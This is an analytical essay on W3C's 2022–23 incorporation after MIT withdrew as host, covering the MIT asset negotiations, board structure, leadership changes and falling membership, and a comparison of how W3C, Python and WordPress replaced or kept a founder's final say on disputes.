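W3C could not sign a contract until 2023 because it was not a legal entity. W3C (2019), a plan for incorporating the consortium, describes it as a series of contracts. Its four hosts (MIT, Keio University, ERCIM and Beihang University) had agreements with each other. A company that joined W3C signed with one of the hosts and paid in dollars, euros, yen or yuan. The host could keep 9 per cent of the fee and credited the rest to W3C. Each host employed staff on its own terms for pay, pensions and holidays.

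The hosting arrangement suited W3C as a young organisation. Few people had heard of it in 1994, and the hosts' names gave it instant credibility. Between 2008 and 2010, a weak economy and company mergers quickly cut W3C's revenue. It got through with the help of the hosts' financial strength and a grant from the Internet Society, the non-profit group that had taken over .org.

By 2019 the drawbacks of the host system were clear. Each host received its own share of the fees and hired in its own country, so W3C had too few staff in some important countries without a host. Some staff may have earned less than the market rate because university pay scales had not kept up with demand for web developers. Managers also had to apply four sets of employment rules within one team.

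### Thirteen years of plans and one deadline

W3C had been considering incorporation since at least 2009, when a task force wrote an interim report on it. In 2015 another group proposed a launch in January 2019, but the hosts did not agree in time. The 2019 plan moved the date to January 2021, which W3C also missed.

The 2019 plan was cautious. W3C was to raise a $10 million reserve before launching, on top of the start-up costs. The money was supposed to come from foundations, internet organisations or the hosts, and not from a few companies with a commercial interest in the web. In late 2019 W3C would decide whether it had enough to go ahead. If it didn't, it could wait a year, or drop the idea and sign a new agreement with the hosts lasting until the end of 2024.

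W3C's *Continued Host (Partner) relationship* (2018) proposed that the hosts become "partners", which would keep employing some of the staff, run research projects and each have a seat on the new board. Staff who had spent decades building up a pension would not have to leave their employer. W3C's managers thought the proposal would be much weaker without the hosts, and the 2019 plan listed losing their support as the largest risk.

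In April 2022, AdExchanger's *The W3C Is At A Crossroads For The Web And Itself* reported that MIT would not renew its contract when it ended that December. The article gave no reason, and described MIT as W3C's main financial safety net. Beihang was the other host best placed to replace MIT, but it would have needed years to prepare, and Chinese rules limited how many foreign staff it could take on.

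The plan to incorporate already existed, but MIT's decision to withdraw meant W3C could no longer wait. While MIT was willing to continue, a failed fundraising campaign would have delayed the plan by another year. Without MIT, the US staff would have no employer and the members who had signed with MIT would have no contract.

The people who could have prepared for this had done little. A steering committee of the hosts had to approve major changes, but AdExchanger's sources said it did not meet in 2020. It also rejected a proposal for an interim board. The Advisory Board, which members elect, could only advise. Dave Raggett, who led W3C's work on data standards, complained that "those who could make decisions seem unwilling."

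### Six months to build a corporation

In June 2022, W3C announced the remaining steps, which were to adopt bylaws, apply for charitable status, elect a board, and then transfer the staff, member contracts and operations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Press reports that MIT will not renew its hosting contract |
| 28 June | W3C announces that it will become a non-profit corporation |
| September | Members elect the first seven directors |
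| 1 October | The directors' terms begin |
| 17 November | MIT offers terms for the transfer |
| Shortly before 10 December | MIT sends a draft contract that is worse for W3C |
| 19 December | W3C announces that its chief executive has stepped down |
| 23 December | W3C announces an asset transfer agreement with MIT |
| January 2023 | The new corporation starts work |

The new directors had three months to finish negotiating with MIT, which held member fees, contracts and intellectual property that the corporation needed to operate.

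Most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from one of those directors, Robin Berjon (2022), who posted an account on 16 December, during the negotiations. He wrote that MIT's November terms were unfair because they made W3C bear the cost of "MIT's questionable accounting practices" and broke earlier agreements, but that they gave W3C enough money to continue. The December draft gave W3C much less money and transferred liabilities far larger than the accompanying assets. The board kept negotiating and looked for ways to collect revenue sooner.

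Berjon expected the board to reject the transfer. Pixel Envy's *Negotiations Between MIT and the New W3C Organization* quotes a post in which he warned that there would probably be no working non-profit on 1 January. Many people who relied on W3C learned of the danger from social media. On 19 December the developer Martynas Jusevičius asked on a W3C mailing list why nobody there was discussing it.

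This account comes from one side's negotiator, Berjon, who had a reason to put public pressure on MIT. W3C's lawyer, Wendy Seltzer, had said in the spring that MIT would not "leave us in the lurch", and it didn't. But Berjon's description of the bargaining is plausible, because a bad offer became harder for W3C to refuse as January approached. MIT was not free to walk away either, because members had already paid it for services, and it would have remained responsible for those contracts if the board had rejected the deal.

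Daniela Rus, who directs the MIT laboratory that housed W3C, had also served on the new corporation's board, according to MIT News' *World Wide Web Consortium is now public interest nonprofit organization*. Each host had the right to a seat, so MIT could be represented on the board that was bargaining with it. The 2019 plan had foreseen a similar conflict in W3C's management, and let partners' representatives vote on most matters but not on how much money their own institutions would receive.

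W3C (2022) announced the agreement on 23 December, nine days before the deadline. According to W3C's *Fundraising policy* (2025), the corporation's charitable status dates from the same day.

### How thin the new corporation was

The corporation had existed on paper since 2019, when W3C registered it in Delaware. *World Wide Web Consortium Inc. 2022 Form 990*, the corporation's tax return for the year before the launch, lists no employees, $57,450 in revenue and $116,411 in spending. At the end of 2022, the corporation had $956,000 in assets and $1,012,000 in liabilities, a shortfall of $56,000. Some of the liabilities may have been 2023 fees that members had paid early, since the board was trying to bring revenue forward.

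W3C therefore launched without the $10 million that its own plan had required.

Later accounts give a rough idea of what MIT's transfer was worth. Siviq, a website that republishes US tax data on non-profits, lists the corporation's net assets as $3.57 million at the end of 2024, after a surplus of $1.70 million that year. Assuming no other adjustments, its net assets were therefore about $1.9 million at the start of 2024. It had begun 2023 with slightly negative net assets, so MIT's transfer and the 2023 surplus or deficit together came to about $1.9 million.

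### A board with a member majority

W3C members can vote for directors, and each has one vote whatever its size or fee. ITEGA's *W3C now seeks nominees to new governing board of directors* (2022) describes how the 13 voting seats were to be divided: seven filled by members, one for each of the four hosts, and two filled by the board itself. Berners-Lee has a non-voting seat on the board. In 2023, councils took over his power to rule on objections to standards.

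The seats have since changed hands as MIT left and the board's own choices lapsed.

| Voting directors | End of 2022 | September 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected by members | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Appointed by hosts or partners | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Chosen by the board | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The tax return for 2022 confirms that year's total of 12. W3C's 2024 election announcement, *Consortium Members elect Board of Directors*, named partner directors from ERCIM, Beihang and WCAP (a Japanese organisation that works with Keio), but none from MIT.

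On a full board of 13, the seven elected directors can pass an ordinary decision even if everyone else opposes it, a much stronger position than ICANN's five elected directors had. But this majority depends on the number of partners. If W3C added a fifth partner and filled both of the board's own seats, the elected directors would have seven of 14 votes, and members would need an eighth seat to keep their majority.

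Members also choose people who don't work for a member, since a candidate only needs a member's nomination. In 2026 one candidate worked for Thales, a defence company that had not joined W3C, and another was an independent consultant whose expenses five Japanese publishers had agreed to pay. This widens the choice, but it also lets a member support a candidate without attaching its own name to the seat.

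### Two chief executives leave

Jeff Jaffe, the chief executive who had led the preparations, stepped down in December 2022 after 12 years. W3C (2022) announced his departure on 19 December, during the dispute with MIT. It credited him with a central part in the transition but did not say why he was leaving. Ralph Swick, the chief operating officer, took over temporarily and was still president when accountants prepared the 2022 tax return in November 2023.

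By August 2024 Seth Dobbs was W3C's chief executive, and the hardest part of the transition seemed to be over. Theresa O'Connor of Apple, who ran unsuccessfully for the board that year, wrote in her *Candidate Statement for the W3C Board of Directors election* (2024) that W3C was near the end of its transformation. She expected the next board to concentrate on keeping a stable organisation running.

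Two years later Dobbs left as well. W3C gave no reason in its notice, which announced that the board had appointed Dominique Hazaël-Massieux interim chief executive with immediate effect. Dobbs was still writing for the W3C blog as chief executive in March 2026, and by September the blog's monthly newsletter came from Hazaël-Massieux.

Hazaël-Massieux already sat on the board as the director appointed by ERCIM and knew the organisation, but the choice also put a former host's appointee in charge of the staff. In September ERCIM reappointed Hazaël-Massieux to the board, so one of the board's ten voting directors was running the organisation it oversees. This arrangement is tolerable for a few months, but it would become a serious weakness if the search for a permanent chief executive were long.

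### What the 2026 candidates wrote

Eleven people stood for the seven elected seats in September 2026, after a twelfth withdrew. In statements that W3C published, the candidates described an organisation in trouble.

Léonie Watson, who had been one of the board's two leaders, listed "declining membership" and "our current financial predicament" among W3C's problems in her own copy of the statement. Florian Rivoal, chair of the finance committee, wrote that some financial issues "took far too long to uncover" and that the committee had to keep asking questions and investigating discrepancies. Koichi Moriyama, who had been on the board since the beginning, said the second term had not been easy either. Jaunita Flessas, a lawyer standing for the first time, wrote that W3C had re-formed as an independent non-profit but "has not yet finished becoming one". She wanted finances ready for audit,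 clearer staffing and "bylaws that actually work".

Watson and Rivoal's admissions are more credible than newcomers' criticisms because the two were defending their own record and had reason to play the problems down, though neither gave figures. Newcomers have reason to exaggerate, since they benefit if voters think the existing board has failed. Google's representative wrote of an "exceptional crisis" in a statement supporting a newcomer.

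The members re-elected both of them. W3C's *Consortium Members elect Board of Directors* (2026) announced on 28 September that all five sitting directors who stood had kept their seats: Watson, Rivoal, Moriyama, Chris Needham of the BBC and Hongru (Judy) Zhu of Alibaba. O'Connor won a seat this time, as did Avneesh Singh of the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing. Flessas lost, along with the candidates from Microsoft, Oracle and Thales. The winners' terms run until 30 September 2028.

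By then O'Connor had changed her emphasis, warning that a board made up only of insiders might miss problems it was too close to see. She asked for independent outsiders in the two seats that the board fills itself, both of which were empty when the new board took office.

### Fewer members, and a surplus that may mislead

W3C had 460 members in July 2022, more than 400 when the new legal body launched in January 2023, and more than 330 in January 2026, according to its *Who we are* (2026). Its *Our members* page listed 309 in November 2026. Membership therefore fell by 151, or about a third, in a little over four years, including a drop of more than 20 in the last ten months.

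Membership fees are W3C's main income, but members pay different amounts, so losing a third of them would not necessarily cut fee income by a third. In 2024, the most recent year with full figures, W3C received $8.71 million and spent $7.01 million. At that rate of spending, its revenue could fall by about a fifth before it ran a deficit. If revenue fell by a third and spending stayed the same, W3C would lose about $1.2 million a year, and its net assets would last about three years.

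The 2024 surplus probably makes W3C's finances look stronger than they were. In November of that year, W3C (2024) announced a $660,037 Ford Foundation grant, which has since run out, to support accessibility work until July 2026. US accounting rules often require a charity to record such a grant in full when the donor commits the money, even if the charity will spend it over several years. If W3C did this, the surplus without the grant was closer to $1 million, and part of its net assets was already committed to accessibility work.

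### Did the browser makers take the work elsewhere?

One explanation for the decline long predates the transition. Browser makers have another place to write standards, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera started it in 2004 because they disagreed with W3C's plan to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter successor. They wanted to extend the HTML that existing sites used, and browsers adopted their approach.

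For years W3C and WHATWG both published versions of HTML, and developers could not be sure which one was authoritative. In May 2019 the two groups agreed that WHATWG would maintain HTML and the DOM, a related standard that defines how programs read and change a page. W3C stopped developing rival versions, but it takes part in the work at WHATWG and can endorse WHATWG's text as a W3C standard.

W3C gave up control of its best-known standard to the companies that implement it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up WHATWG's Steering Group. *A W3C council must give reasons* (Robertson, 2026) compares the two rulebooks and finds that WHATWG requires support from two implementers before it adds a feature. Someone who objects can appeal to the Steering Group, which must decide but does not have to give reasons. Robertson discloses that she once directed an employer's funding to W3C and that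 her article favours W3C's process, but the rules she describes are public.

The agreement gave companies less reason to pay for W3C membership, especially those that cared mainly about HTML, because people can contribute to WHATWG for free. But the timing makes it a poor explanation for the recent fall in membership, since W3C still had 460 members three years after signing and the losses came later.

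The browser makers are still involved in W3C. In the 2026 board election, Apple's candidate won a seat, while Google's nominee and a Microsoft employee backed by another member lost. This suggests that the browser makers cannot control a board election when every member has one vote. In 2022 AdExchanger suggested that these companies could finance the new body in return for board seats, and some W3C participants feared this would turn it into a vendor-run organisation. The board has avoided that outcome, but it also lacks the money those companies might have paid.

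W3C still competes with other standards bodies, most obviously WHATWG. Rivoal wrote that W3C needed to re-establish itself as an attractive place to develop standards, and Alibaba wrote in its statement for Zhu that W3C had to sharpen what it offers compared with other venues.

### Other explanations for the decline

MIT's terms cannot by themselves account for the financial problem that became public in 2026, though W3C's supporters might find that explanation the most natural. If the terms had been as damaging as Berjon feared, W3C should have struggled immediately, but it had built up $3.57 million by the end of 2024. A better settlement would have given it a larger reserve.

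The loss of MIT's safety net is a more convincing explanation, but it shows only why a fall in income is dangerous, not why income falls. In 2008 a host could carry W3C through a bad year. In 2026 W3C had to rely on its reserve, which at the end of 2024 would have covered six months of spending. Partnership on AI, which is not generally considered rich, had enough for ten months at the same date.

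Judging by Rivoal's account, weak oversight made matters worse. His committee could have proposed savings or higher fees sooner if it had known about the problems earlier. But oversight was also poor before 2023, when the steering committee that governed W3C hardly met. The new board, by contrast, had a finance committee, which eventually found the discrepancies. Incorporation may have revealed some problems that the hosts' separate accounts used to hide.

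None of this shows why so many members left. According to Seltzer, many advertising technology and publishing companies had joined in the years before 2022, when browser makers were planning changes to online advertising. Some may have left once that debate mattered less to them, so membership in 2022 may have been unusually high.

W3C may also have lost members through the transfer itself. It wanted every member to sign a contract with the new corporation in place of the one with its host, and having to sign again makes a company reconsider its membership. The 2019 plan anticipated this. It proposed letting reluctant members keep renewing with their host for a while, and advised W3C not to publicise the option. MIT's departure would have ended that option for the members whose contracts it held.

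Some companies probably left because W3C had less to offer them after HTML moved, and the transition gave them an occasion to reconsider their membership. A small reserve and late information probably then turned a gradual loss of members into a financial problem. The evidence for the small reserve and late information is fairly good, but the evidence about members' motives is thin because W3C publishes the number of members without their reasons for leaving.

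W3C's membership shows the main sign of stagnation, but the organization shows no sign of capture and is clearly independent of MIT.

### A safer order for leaving a host

The most useful lesson is that an organisation that expects to leave a host should settle the division of assets and debts while both sides still want the relationship to continue, preferably in the hosting contract. The 2019 plan was to reach agreement with each host nine months before the transfer, so that staff could make plans, and to have final contracts in December. MIT and W3C reached their agreement nine days before the transfer. Berjon's complaint that MIT had ignored earlier agreements suggests that a general promise is not enough, so the contract needs to list which fees, debts, trademarks and staff obligations will move.

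This matters to C2PA and the Model Context Protocol, whose hosts own their names. No host has threatened to leave either of them, but in 2019 MIT had not yet threatened to leave W3C.

W3C's plan was also right to require a reserve of ten million dollars before launch. At the 2024 rate of spending, that would have lasted about 17 months, enough time to find a new chief executive and change the fees without a crisis. But W3C could only enforce this rule while MIT was willing to wait. A host should therefore give enough notice for a fundraising campaign, which takes more than a few months.

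A host's appointee should not vote on the host's own contract. W3C's planners applied this rule to annual budgets, and the same reasoning applies to the transfer of assets, which is the largest payment the two sides will negotiate.

The new body also has to check contracts that refer to the old arrangements. Robertson points out that the 2019 agreement with WHATWG still gives W3C's Director the final say, on W3C's side, in disputes over endorsing HTML. Berners-Lee held that post, and W3C has since moved the handling of objections elsewhere. Such clauses cause no trouble until a dispute depends on who holds the power.

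Finally, both sides need accounts that an outsider has checked. An independent audit of W3C's money at MIT, completed before the talks began, would have given the directors a common starting point for arguing over liabilities. Needham, who chairs the audit committee, mentions audit firms in the United States and China, so the yearly audits that W3C promised at its launch have evidently begun. But W3C's *Corporation* page lists tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and no audited statements. Members may see more in private, but a foundation or company deciding whether to support W3C from outside has to rely on figures that end before the trouble its directors describe.

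## Replacing the founder's final word on disputes

W3C's new corporation could sign contracts and employ staff, but someone still had to settle disputes that the people writing a standard could not resolve themselves. For most of W3C's history, Tim Berners-Lee did this as its Director. Guido van Rossum, founder of the programming language Python, and Matt Mullenweg, founder of the website software WordPress, also had the final word on disputes in their projects. W3C gave Berners-Lee's final word to a committee drawn mainly from two elected bodies, and Python gave van Rossum's to a council that its developers elect directly, while Mullenweg kept his.

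### The Director's ruling

W3C tries to decide by consensus. Anyone who thinks a decision is wrong, including people whose employers don't belong to W3C, can file a formal objection, which W3C must consider and answer. The objector has to give reasons and should suggest a change that would solve the problem. An objection can concern the text of a standard or the charter of a working group, which sets out what the group may work on.

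Until 2023 the Director ruled on these objections. Under the W3C (2018) process document, the Director was also the lead technical architect, who proposed and approved new groups, appointed their chairs and judged whether consensus existed. People who objected to a new group were therefore appealing to the Director, who had proposed it.

Berners-Lee often delegated rulings on disputes. Anne van Kesteren, a web standards engineer, objected to an accessibility specification and found the process painful. His *My Formal Objection to WAI-ARIA* (2011) reports that someone Berners-Lee had appointed usually ruled in his place and typically sided with the working group. The ruling still carried Berners-Lee's name, which was the main reason people accepted it.

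### Copy protection in the browser

The hardest test of this power concerned copy protection. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a standard way for web pages to work with the software that decrypts and plays protected films. Viewers previously had to install a plugin. EME does not define the decryption software, which is usually secret. Critics feared that companies would use laws against getting around copy protection, such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to target legitimate research.

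EFF, a W3C member, formally objected to W3C working on copy protection at all. In 2013 Berners-Lee overrode the objection and decided that playing protected content was within the scope of the group responsible for HTML, as EFF reported at the time.

As a compromise, EFF then offered to stop opposing EME if W3C's members promised not to use anti-circumvention law in connection with the standard unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. The promise, which W3C called a covenant, would have protected people who looked for security flaws, adapted videos for disabled viewers or archived the web.

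The two sides disagreed about how much support the covenant had. W3C said an overwhelming majority of participants rejected it, while EFF (2017) argued that W3C had never put the question to its membership. Both could be right, since the participants in a discussion are not the whole membership. Opposition to extending the working group's charter was considerable. Le Hégaret (2017), who managed W3C's projects, counted about 23 objections.

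Berners-Lee ruled on the objections to Encrypted Media Extensions on 6 July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorts them into seven groups and gives a reason for setting each group aside. Berners-Lee asked the editors to gather the scattered security and privacy rules in one place. He supported the idea of protecting researchers, but did not think a minority's request for a covenant should block work that the members had chartered. He agreed entirely that encrypted films would be hard to archive, but blamed copyright law and ruled the point out of scope.

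W3C's rules allowed an appeal if at least 5 per cent of members supported it. EFF appealed, and Mercier (2017) announced that the appeal had passed the threshold. According to EFF, this was the first appeal against the Director in W3C's history. W3C (2017) reported that 108 members then voted for the Director's decision, 57 voted against it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned.

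In its resignation letter, EFF accused W3C of letting one side of a debate impose its will while claiming to work by consensus. Jeff Jaffe, then W3C's chief executive, defended the process in *Reflections on the EME debate*. He called the debate one of the most divisive in W3C's history, but thought the critics had improved the standard's security, privacy and accessibility.

The vote is good evidence that Berners-Lee was not defying W3C's members, because nearly two thirds of those who took a side agreed with him. But fewer than half of the more than 400 members voted, and they voted only on whether they approved of the decision to publish. The covenant was not on the ballot, so the appeal did not address EFF's main complaint.

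### Why W3C did not choose another Director

As Berners-Lee withdrew from day-to-day work, W3C had to decide who would settle disputes after him. W3C (2023) explained why it rejected the obvious alternatives. It doubted it could find a new Director capable and respected enough to hold such power over an organisation that had grown so much. A technical director would have been no easier to find, and few objections are only technical. Three professional arbiters would have needed an income that left them independent.

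W3C's staff could have ruled on objections, but they lacked Berners-Lee's legitimacy and might have put funding ahead of the right answer. Having members vote on every objection would have turned each one into a political campaign. W3C also considered upholding objections only when someone had broken its procedures, but most disputes are also about substance.

W3C settled on a council made up of its chief executive and its two elected bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The Advisory Board knew W3C's procedures but could previously only advise, and the Technical Architecture Group looks after the overall design of the web. While Berners-Lee was still Director, he let W3C test the idea with five trial councils, which ruled on objections under his authority. According to a post on tantek.com, he counted as a member of at least two of them but took no part in their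 final decisions.

The members approved the new process in 2023, and it took effect that June. Berners-Lee became Emeritus Director, as W3C (2023) announced.

### How a council reaches a ruling

W3C forms a separate council for each disputed decision. The process document that W3C (2023) adopted sets out the steps:

1. W3C's staff investigate and try to find a solution that the objector accepts. If they fail, they have 90 days from the filing of the objection to start forming a council. They also write a report, which can recommend an outcome.
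2. The council should be ready to start within another 45 days. Its potential members are the Advisory Board, the Technical Architecture Group and the chief executive. The Advisory Board has nine to eleven elected members. The Technical Architecture Group has eight elected members, three appointed by the staff and Berners-Lee, who is a member for life.
3. The potential members decide whether anyone should be excluded. The staff list possible reasons for excluding each person, the W3C community can add to the list, and the people concerned can reply. A simple majority of those voting is enough to dismiss someone, and nobody votes on their own case.
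4. The council can skip the remaining steps in two ways. If every potential member who has not given up their seat votes for the staff's recommendation, it takes effect. Two thirds can also hand the decision to the board of directors, an officer of the corporation or named staff, and cannot take it back.
5. Otherwise the council picks a chair and deliberates in private. It should aim for a unanimous decision. If it cannot agree, a simple majority decides and the chair breaks ties. When two members with the same employer vote the same way, their ballots count as one.
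6. The council publishes a report that answers each argument in the objection. It names the people who took part but not who held which view. Members who disagree can add a minority opinion.
7. W3C's member organisations then have three weeks to appeal. If 5 per cent of them support the appeal, all members vote, and the ruling falls if more vote to reject it than to approve it.

With 309 members, 5 per cent means 16 organisations. W3C (2025) made appeals harder to win when few members vote, and added an earlier round of comments on charters in the hope of reducing objections.

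The members would elect 17 to 19 of the about two dozen people on a full council. Berners-Lee would have one vote at most, so his life membership does not restore the power he gave up. The post on tantek.com argued that life members should not vote at all.

No member of a W3C council is automatically excluded from a dispute, not even someone who filed the objection. W3C feared that voluntary recusal would remove the most scrupulous people. An automatic rule would have required a definition of an involved party, and every definition W3C considered seemed both too narrow and too broad. For example, it was unclear whether the rule should exclude everyone at a large company because one colleague had worked on the standard. Excluding everyone with an opinion would also have excluded most of the experts.

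This reasoning is sensible for technical questions, but it leaves room for unfairness. At a March 2023 meeting, a participant worried that an objector might have a voice inside the council while the working group's chair had to rely on the staff's report (W3C, 2023). W3C replied to such worries by saying that people with a strong stake had deliberately held back during the trials. Outsiders can't check this because the deliberations are confidential.

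The council can overturn a decision but can't write a replacement. According to W3C's guidebook for these cases, the group responsible has to find a new way forward, and the objector has to make a convincing case without expecting the council to do the research. This limits the council's workload but favours objectors with the time and staff to gather evidence.

### What the councils have decided

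By July 2026, W3C listed ten completed cases under the new process.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Council overruled the objections | Ethical web principles; privacy principles; charters for federated identity and RDF-star (a data format); digital credentials |
| Everyone adopted the staff's recommendation without a full council | Charters for web payments and privacy; W3C's vision statement |
| Council upheld the objection | Vibration |
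| Council delegated the decision | Charter for private advertising technology |

The most recent case concerned a draft W3C standard for websites to request digital identity documents through the browser. The draft relied on an international standard for mobile driving licences that is not free to read. The objector argued that this would make the W3C standard harder to review and use, and that W3C should use its influence to make the international standard free to read.

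W3C (2026) published the council's unanimous decision to overrule the objection. The council agreed that relying on a paid document was a problem. But governments already issue licences based on that document, so leaving it out would have pushed developers towards less secure ways of presenting the licences. The council called this a narrow exception and recommended stricter rules for future cases. Marcos Cáceres, an editor of the draft, gave up his seat on the council, and nobody was dismissed. The minority report did not dispute the outcome, but some members would simply have endorsed the staff's report.

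The case took about four months, from the objection in February 2026 to the decision in June. The objector lost but got a detailed answer and a promise that W3C would keep pressing for free access.

The council has upheld only one objection, and that decision went against the staff. It concerned the vibration standard, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate. Caceres (2024), writing from Apple, asked W3C to declare the standard obsolete, partly because Firefox only appeared to support it. Çelik (2024) supported the proposal on behalf of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Another member objected that W3C should fix the standard's privacy problems instead of retiring it. In W3C's *Team report on Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* (2025), the staff recommended overruling the objection.

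The council disagreed, and the standard kept its status. Le Hégaret (2025) announced the ruling in *Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* in September 2025, 11 months after Mozilla submitted its review. The council also warned the working group that some members would probably object again unless the group had a plan for getting several browsers to support vibration.

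This ruling shows that the council does not simply approve what the staff recommend, but it is weaker evidence that the council is independent of large companies. Although the council ruled against the position of two browser makers, W3C withheld the objector's name, so the objector may also have been a large company.

The advertising case shows how a council can fail to decide. W3C wanted a group to design advertising features for browsers that would protect users' privacy. 51Degrees (2022), a data company, objected to the group's proposed charter in September 2022. W3C reviewed the charter again in 2023, and a member objected that it had not changed materially. That member, quoted in W3C's *Formal Objection (charter review 2023)* (2023), also cited court evidence of a meeting between the chief executives of Apple and Google.

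The council voted to let W3C's chief executive decide the dispute. W3C's *Private Advertising Technology Working Group Charter* (2024) gives the group's start date as 12 November 2024, 26 months after the first objection. W3C had avoided giving such disputes to the staff because of their interest in funding, but here the head of the staff settled one in which members on both sides had large sums of money at stake. The rules allowed this, and the alternative may have been a longer wait.

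Delay was a problem from the beginning. In one of the trials, Apple, Google and Mozilla objected to the charter of the group that writes standards for subtitles. Google settled with the group before the council formed, and Apple withdrew its objection after the council suggested a compromise. The council then overruled Mozilla, which still thought the charter did too little to ensure that at least two independent products would support each feature.

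The ruling came 396 days after the members' review closed. W3C (2023) compared each stage with its draft limit. It took 215 days to start forming the council instead of 90, 37 days to convene it, within the limit of 45, and 144 days to decide instead of 45. The council's chair stepped down partway through, and W3C was setting up its new corporation at the same time. The digital credentials case was much faster, which suggests that the deadlines have helped, though it involved only one objector.

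### Python elects a council

Guido van Rossum released Python in 1991. Its developers called him their Benevolent Dictator for Life, the title that the Model Context Protocol's Lead Maintainers now use. People proposed changes to the language in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), and van Rossum accepted or rejected them or chose someone else to decide.

In 2018 Guido van Rossum, Python's founder, accepted PEP 572, which let programmers give a value a name in the middle of an expression. Many developers thought it would make code harder to read, and the argument became bitter. On 12 July he told the core developers, the people trusted to change Python's code, that he was stepping down. He was tired of fighting for a proposal only to find that "so many people despise my decisions". He did not appoint a successor and left them to work out how to govern themselves.

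The core developers wrote seven competing proposals. One would have replaced van Rossum with another single leader, and a second with three leaders. A third would have used a council of people from outside the core team, and a fourth had no central authority. PEP 8016, by Nathaniel Smith and Donald Stufft, proposed a five-person Steering Council with broad powers that it should use as little as possible.

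Over two weeks in December 2018, 62 core developers, about two thirds of those eligible, ranked the seven proposals and an eighth option, further discussion. PEP 8016 beat every other option in head-to-head comparisons. The core developers elected the first council, which included van Rossum, in early February 2019. By then, Python had gone nearly seven months without anyone who had clear authority to accept a disputed change.

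PEP 13 contains the resulting rules. The core developers elect all five council members after each main release of Python, now yearly. The council can accept or reject proposals, but it cannot change its own rules. The core developers can change them by a two-thirds vote, and can remove one council member or all five by the same majority. Council members with a conflict of interest are expected to step aside, unlike those on a W3C council.

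No more than two of the five council members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates in an election share an employer, the one with the fewest votes loses the seat to the next candidate. If a council member changes jobs and breaks the limit, someone has to resign. The council reached the limit in 2022 and 2023, when two Google employees, Thomas Wouters and Gregory P. Smith, served together.

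The council has made decisions that van Rossum might have found just as painful. In 2021 it accepted pattern matching, a large addition to the language that divided developers. Van Rossum had co-written the proposal and needed approval from a council he no longer sat on. That April, maintainers of popular libraries warned that a planned change to how Python handles type annotations would break their software, and the council postponed it within about a week.

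A decision that required more work concerned the global interpreter lock, which generally prevents a Python program's threads from running on several processor cores at once. Sam Gross, an engineer at Meta, proposed making the lock optional in January 2023. The council announced in July that it intended to accept the proposal and formally accepted it in October, on condition that the change be gradual and reversible. Meta had promised three engineer-years of work. A company can therefore influence Python without a seat on the council, by paying for work that volunteers could not do alone.

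The council's decisions about people have been more controversial than its decisions about the language. In August 2024 it suspended a long-serving core developer for three months on the recommendation of a conduct committee, and some colleagues thought the penalty unfair. They could stand for the council or vote against its members at the next election, which nobody could do under van Rossum.

The electorate is still small. About 90 people could vote in 2018, and existing core developers elect new core developers. Millions of people who write Python have no vote. ICANN's experience with public elections suggests this is a reasonable compromise, since core developers know the subject and one another. But they also share interests that ordinary users may not.

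### WordPress keeps its founder

Matt Mullenweg and Mike Little started WordPress in 2003. It now runs more than two fifths of all websites. In 2005, Mullenweg founded Automattic, which sells hosting and other services for WordPress sites.

Mullenweg kept much of his authority over WordPress after an apparent handover in 2010, when Automattic gave the trademarks to a new charity, the WordPress Foundation. The foundation licensed their commercial use back to Automattic, and Mullenweg sits on the foundation's small board. He also leads the software project and personally owns WordPress.org, the website from which WordPress sites download updates, themes and plugins (add-on programs). The foundation has no authority over that website.

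The website gave Mullenweg a power that neither Berners-Lee nor van Rossum had. In September 2024 he publicly attacked WP Engine, a large hosting company whose main investor is the private equity firm Silver Lake. He complained that it earned a lot from WordPress but contributed only about 40 hours of work a week, compared with nearly 4,000 from Automattic, and that its use of the WordPress name confused customers. Automattic wanted 8 per cent of WP Engine's revenue, payable in money or in work on WordPress, but WP Engine refused.

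On 25 September Mullenweg cut WP Engine off from WordPress.org, so its customers could no longer update their sites in the normal way. He restored access two days later to give the company time to prepare, then cut it off again on 1 October. WP Engine sued him and Automattic the next day in a federal court in California. WordPress.org soon required anyone logging in to tick a box saying they had no connection with WP Engine. On 12 October it took over the listing of Advanced Custom Fields, a popular WP Engine plugin, and replaced the plugin with its own version.

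Mullenweg's complaint deserves some sympathy. Companies that profit from free software without helping to maintain it are a common problem, and a trademark owner can object to uses that mislead customers. But Mullenweg ran a competitor, led the project, owned the website and was a director of the charity that owned the trademarks. No neutral party decided whether WP Engine had done anything wrong or what the penalty should be.

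On 10 December 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, requiring the defendants to restore WP Engine's access and return the plugin listing within 72 hours. In September 2025 she dismissed the antitrust and extortion claims, but allowed WP Engine to rewrite some of them and let other claims go ahead. Automattic countersued over trademarks the following month. By the end of 2025 neither side had won a final judgment.

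A court can protect a company's legal rights, but it can't decide how WordPress should be run. In December 2024 Joost de Valk, who created a widely used WordPress plugin, publicly called for a board to take over from Mullenweg. Karim Marucchi, who runs a WordPress agency, supported reform. The next month Mullenweg encouraged both men and several others to start their own version of the software and closed their WordPress.org accounts, and they had no elected body to appeal to.

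Contributors have other ways of putting pressure on Matt Mullenweg. In October 2024, 159 Automattic employees accepted severance pay offered to anyone who disagreed with his direction. In June 2025, a group of WordPress developers announced FAIR, a system hosted by the Linux Foundation that lets sites get plugins without depending on WordPress.org. Anyone may copy the WordPress code, as with the Model Context Protocol, but whoever does so would still have to persuade millions of site owners and plugin makers to move.

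WordPress also depended heavily on its founder's company, Automattic. In January 2025 Automattic cut its contribution to about 45 hours a week to match WP Engine's, and the project planned only one major release that year. Automattic returned to the work in May, and a second release followed in December.

### Committee, elected council or founder

| | W3C council | Python Steering Council | WordPress founder |
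|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the decision-makers | Member organisations elect most of them | Core developers elect all five | Nobody |
| Time taken in the cases above | Four to 26 months | About a week to nine months | Days |
| Limit on one employer | Matching votes from one employer count once | At most two of five seats | None |
| Who can overturn a ruling | Members, by a vote | Core developers can replace the council | A court, if a law applies |

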